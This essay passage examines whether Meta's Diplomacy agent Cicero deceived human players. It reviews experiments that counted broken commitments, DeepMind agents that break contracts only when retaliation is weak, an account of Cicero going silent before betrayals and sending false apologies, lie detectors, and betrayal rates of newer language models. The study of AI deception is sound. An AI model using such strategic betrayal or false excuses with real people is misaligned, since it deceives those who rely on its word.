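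A good argument for the behavioral definition is that a player who loses the North Sea after a false assurance is no better off if the program had no beliefs. Park and colleagues write that debates over definitions "will provide little comfort" if AI systems undermine trust. However, by requiring a systematic pattern, they replace the question of what Cicero intended with the question of how often it misled people, which their examples cannot answer. Their definition also covers both a program that misleads people because doing so helps it reach its goal and one that is merely unreliable, provided that both mislead regularly while pursuing something other than truth. Anyone trying to fix the program would need to know which kind it was, because better filters might help an unreliable program, but one that gains an advantage by misleading people needs a different objective.

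A common reply is that none of this matters because bluffing is part of Diplomacy. Brown and colleagues point out that players have to allow for dishonesty and ordinary changes of plan. A Meta spokesperson similarly responded to the 2024 coverage by saying that Cicero was purely a research project, that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the research in products.

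The fact that Diplomacy allows lying is a reasonable defense of Cicero's conduct toward opponents who had chosen to play a game in which players break promises, but it does not defend Meta's description of that conduct. Meta could have openly built a program that lied. Instead, it said that it had built a largely honest one, and the rules of the game do not affect whether that was true. Researchers also study Diplomacy because they expect its lessons to apply outside the game. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, a study of agents that negotiate in Diplomacy, treats the game as "an abstract analog to real-world negotiation" and is partly about the risk of agents that misrepresent their intentions.

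The more serious objection to Meta's position is that, even granting that every message matched Cicero's plan when it was sent, this is too weak a standard. Meta's researchers treated a promise as a report on the speaker's current plan, but people make promises so that others can rely on what will happen later. England needed to know what France would order at the end of the turn, and it could learn little about that from a plan that might change with the next message. Cicero could therefore be sincere in Meta's sense in every message while its promises remained useless as assurances.

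Human players change their plans too, and one who drops an ally at the last minute for a good reason has not lied. But most of us would expect someone who is going to break a promise to say so if there is time, and would consider it a form of deceit to stay quiet in order to gain by it. Nothing in Cicero's design required it to give such a warning. By that standard, the demilitarized zone episode would count against Cicero even if it had agreed to the zone sincerely, unless it told England before the attack. Wongkamjan and colleagues later tried to measure how often Cicero's orders contradicted its messages.

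## Experiments that counted lies and broken promises

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 new games to find out how often Cicero broke its word. Two to four people played in each game and copies of Cicero filled the other seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats. The researchers recruited the people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in Meta's league, and knew beforehand that bots were playing.

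Before each round of talks, human players entered the moves they planned, and the software logged Cicero's intent. The human players also marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, flagged incoming messages they suspected were lies, and guessed which opponents were bots. The games produced 27,665 messages, 20,270 of them from Cicero.

### From sentences to moves

Checking a promise against an order requires knowing which move the promise refers to. The team used abstract meaning representation, which turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom. Annotators did this by hand for 8,878 messages from earlier games between people. They left 4,412 of the graphs empty because the messages implied no move, and only 598 contained every detail. A language model trained on these examples then parsed the new messages. It scored 66.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap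 with human-made graphs, up from 22.8 before training on any Diplomacy examples.

Suppose player i commits to a move a in a message, and Fᵢ is the set of orders that i finally submits. The measure of a broken commitment is

BC(a, Fᵢ) = 1 if a ∉ Fᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as a commitment. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden and then attacks Norway, the move is scored as 1, a broken commitment, whether Germany lied or changed its mind.

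For persuasion, player i suggests a move a to player j, whose plan before the talks was Pⱼ:

Per(Pⱼ, a, Fⱼ) = 1 if a ∈ Fⱼ and a ∉ Pⱼ, and 0 otherwise

England therefore persuades Germany if Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden at England's suggestion.

### What the games showed

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
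| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.58%) | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

By this count, Cicero broke commitments to people half as often as people broke them to each other. Yet players suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions were unreliable, since recipients caught five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling other humans.

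Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Its advantage also varied by country. As Austria, it averaged 7.9 supply centers and humans averaged 1.0, but as Italy it averaged only 4.1 and humans averaged 3.9.

People got better at spotting Cicero as a game went on. Their average F-score, which combines the share of their identifications that were right with the share of bots they found, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know such programs exist. This evidence is weaker than it looks because most opponents were bots. If the score measures success at finding bots, a player who labeled everyone a bot would also have scored about 0.8. Some of the improvement may have come from players realizing how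 many bots there were.

The persuasion figures depend on how much players trusted Cicero as well as on its skill. These players knew about the bots and were suspicious of Cicero's messages, so Cicero may have been more persuasive in Meta's league, where people took it for human.

The team also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. In a third of the games the three wrote normally, in a third they could exchange only information about moves, and in a third the software replaced their messages with random ones from old games. Exchanging only moves produced the best results, but the gain over random messages was just 0.2 supply centers, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centers. Like Meta's own simulations, these games suggest that conversation between programs matters little, although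 the interval includes a gain of almost a full center.

### How far to trust the count

Experts reviewed 4,792 of the messages for lies. The detector had flagged 39 messages as broken commitments, and the experts judged 20 of these to be lies, a precision of 0.51. They found 28 lies in all, so the detector's recall was 0.71. Parsing errors caused some of the false alarms. In one case Italy agreed to retreat "if Serbia gets dislodged", and the parser interpreted this as a promise to move to Serbia.

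About half the flags were wrong, and these errors may well have made the gap between Cicero and the humans look smaller than it was. The detector flagged 19 of the 4,764 messages that the experts considered honest, or 0.4%. At that rate, about 28 of Cicero's 53 flagged messages to people would be false alarms, compared with about 9 of the 35 between people. Removing them would leave flag rates of 0.36% for Cicero and 1.1% for people. This assumes that the parser handled Cicero's writing as well as it handled human writing, which the published check does not establish.

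Counting broken promises per message favors Cicero because it wrote more messages. A player who surrounds each promise with pleasantries gets a lower rate than one who sends the promise alone, even if both break the same number. The raw counts are comparable because each pairing had one person and one Cicero, and they are close, with 53 promises broken by Cicero and 63 by people. The share of promises broken would have been a better measure.

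The published rates of admitted lies also need correcting. People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues divided both numbers by all 7,395 messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%, a difference of about six times. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Dividing by the messages sent to each audience gives roughly 5.3% and 2.0%, so people lied to Cicero between two and three times as often as to each other.

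These labels are also hard to verify. In a sample of human messages, experts confirmed only 3 of the 75 that the senders had marked as lies. The other 72 may still have been lies, since a player can lie about a friendship or a third party in ways that can't be checked against the orders.

There is no matching figure for Cicero's lies. The logged intents could have provided one, but the team used them only to measure persuasion. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares private plans, announcements and actions, but for newer language models playing simpler games.

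### What the count left out

The detector looked for specific moves and checked only one message back. It caught a short exchange in which France agreed to keep Burgundy clear and then entered it. But it could not recognize a false promise of alliance, and it missed a long exchange in which Germany agreed to demilitarize its border with France and then moved into the Ruhr. Several of the transcript examples that Park and colleagues chose involve promises of this kind, such as the non-aggression agreement with Russia and the demilitarized zone with England, and the detector could easily have missed them.

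Silence does not count as a broken commitment either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, includes an account from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. He said that Cicero generally did not lie about its plans, but stopped writing to a player once it had decided to stab them. When it had merely annoyed a player it was still working with, it often began the next turn by apologizing for not having seen their message in time. Players frequently accepted this and kept cooperating.

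According to Zijlstra, the candidate messages were honest about Cicero's intentions, and the value-based filter rejected all of them as harmful to Cicero's position. In the published design, that filter removed at most three of eight candidates, so either other filters must have helped or the explanation is simplified. Zijlstra also gives no count. Still, the apology was a false excuse that helped Cicero, even if the language model had simply picked it up from human games, as Zijlstra presumes. A detector that compares promised moves with orders would miss both the silence and the excuse.

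Even a perfect count would not refute the transcript examples, because they come from other games, and a program that breaks few promises overall can still have broken those. Some of the 53 messages flagged in the 2024 games were presumably real broken commitments too. A rate also gives a trivial promise the same weight as one that decides the game. But the lower rate is evidence against the broader charge that Cicero "systematically" betrayed its allies, at least if that means more often than people do.

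### Agents that break contracts when it pays

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind describe agents that broke very few agreements but were still entirely opportunistic. The agents negotiated through formal contracts rather than in English. Each contract covered the next turn and specified either peace or an exact set of moves for both sides. When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not.

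The team then allowed some agents to break contracts. One type, the Conditional Deviator, assumed that its partner would keep the contract and looked for the best move on that basis. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

Punishment removed most of this advantage. Sanctioning Agents kept their own contracts, but if a partner broke one, they spent the rest of the game choosing moves to maximize

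Vᵢ − α · Vⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the agent's estimated chance of winning, Vⱼ is the offender's, and α sets how much weight the agent gives to lowering Vⱼ. The team set α to 1, which gives raising Vᵢ and lowering Vⱼ equal weight. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

Finally, the team built a Learned Deviator, which honored its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. The team tuned both thresholds to win against six Sanctioning Agents. The resulting agent kept 99.8% of its peace contracts, or 99.7% in the version with exact moves. In the peace games where it broke a contract, it waited until turn 82 of 101 on average, and it won 53% of those games. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than its opponents.

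The Learned Deviator kept agreements only as long as doing so benefited it, yet it would look very honest if judged by its rate of broken agreements. Although Cicero had no rule for delaying a betrayal until its victims were weak, the example shows why a low rate of broken agreements is poor evidence of honesty.

The simulations may also help explain why people lied to Cicero more than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players thought Cicero did not hold grudges, and in Kramár's games agents gained most by breaking agreements with opponents that did not retaliate. Players may also have felt less guilty about lying to a program.

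### Using Cicero to detect lies

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's estimates of future scores to flag suspicious proposals before the recipient acts on them. Suppose a sender S promises to play p and asks a recipient R to play r. R had planned to play r₀, and S may secretly intend to play q. With u for a player's expected score, the method computes three quantities:

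Bait = u_R(r, p) − u_R(r₀, p)

Switch = u_R(r, p) − u_R(r, q)

Edge = u_S(r, q) − u_S(r₀, q)

Bait is what R would gain by accepting an honest offer, Switch is what R would lose if S broke the promise, and Edge is what S would gain by deceiving R. A small neural network combines these values with the text of the message.

The team tested the detector on 1,000 messages from games between people who had marked their own lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies (precision 0.950), but missed 61 of the 80 lies (recall 0.238). Two-thirds of the lies it missed contained no proposal that could be turned into moves. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model, caught 55% of the lies when asked directly, but fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies. On a large collection of games from Meta without lie labels, the detector flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers confirmed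 72.7% of those. The published result does not separate Cicero's messages from people's, so it gives no lie rate for Cicero.

Edge is close to what Cicero's value-based filter calculated for each candidate message, so Cicero favored messages with a property that the detector treats as a warning sign. Honest proposals usually benefit the sender too, so this doesn't prove that Cicero lied. The detector's one false alarm in the test was a promise from Germany to Russia that Germany kept, even though it could have gained by breaking it.

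### General-purpose language models

Newer language models can play Diplomacy without special training, and at least one group has measured whether they keep their promises. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, followed four models playing France, for eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out promises from France's messages, and another checked them against the orders for that turn. On average, the models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises. The rates varied greatly by type of promise:

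| Model | Non-aggression | Non-interference | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues call these "betrayal rates" and suggest that the models kept promises that demanded little of them and broke those that restricted them. Incompetence could explain part of the pattern, because promises to support or attack require correctly written orders, while a promise not to interfere can be kept by doing nothing. In the group's main benchmark, between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid. The judging is also uncertain. In a check on 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges with different randomness settings agreed 84% of the time, but this measures GPT-4o's consistency rather than its accuracy.

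These figures aren't comparable to Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, including those that promised nothing. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), another test of language models in Diplomacy, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rated 1,864 negotiation messages. For every model tested, it rated over 98% of the messages as matching the sender's stated objectives, but a message can match those objectives and still contain a promise that the player will break.

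The newer models also work differently from Cicero, which had separate components for planning and writing. In the setup Duffy and colleagues built, one general-purpose model writes the messages and later the orders, with no planner or intent filter to keep them consistent. Unlike Cicero's planner, this model could in principle record a plan to reassure a neighbor now and attack later, because it keeps a private diary from turn to turn.
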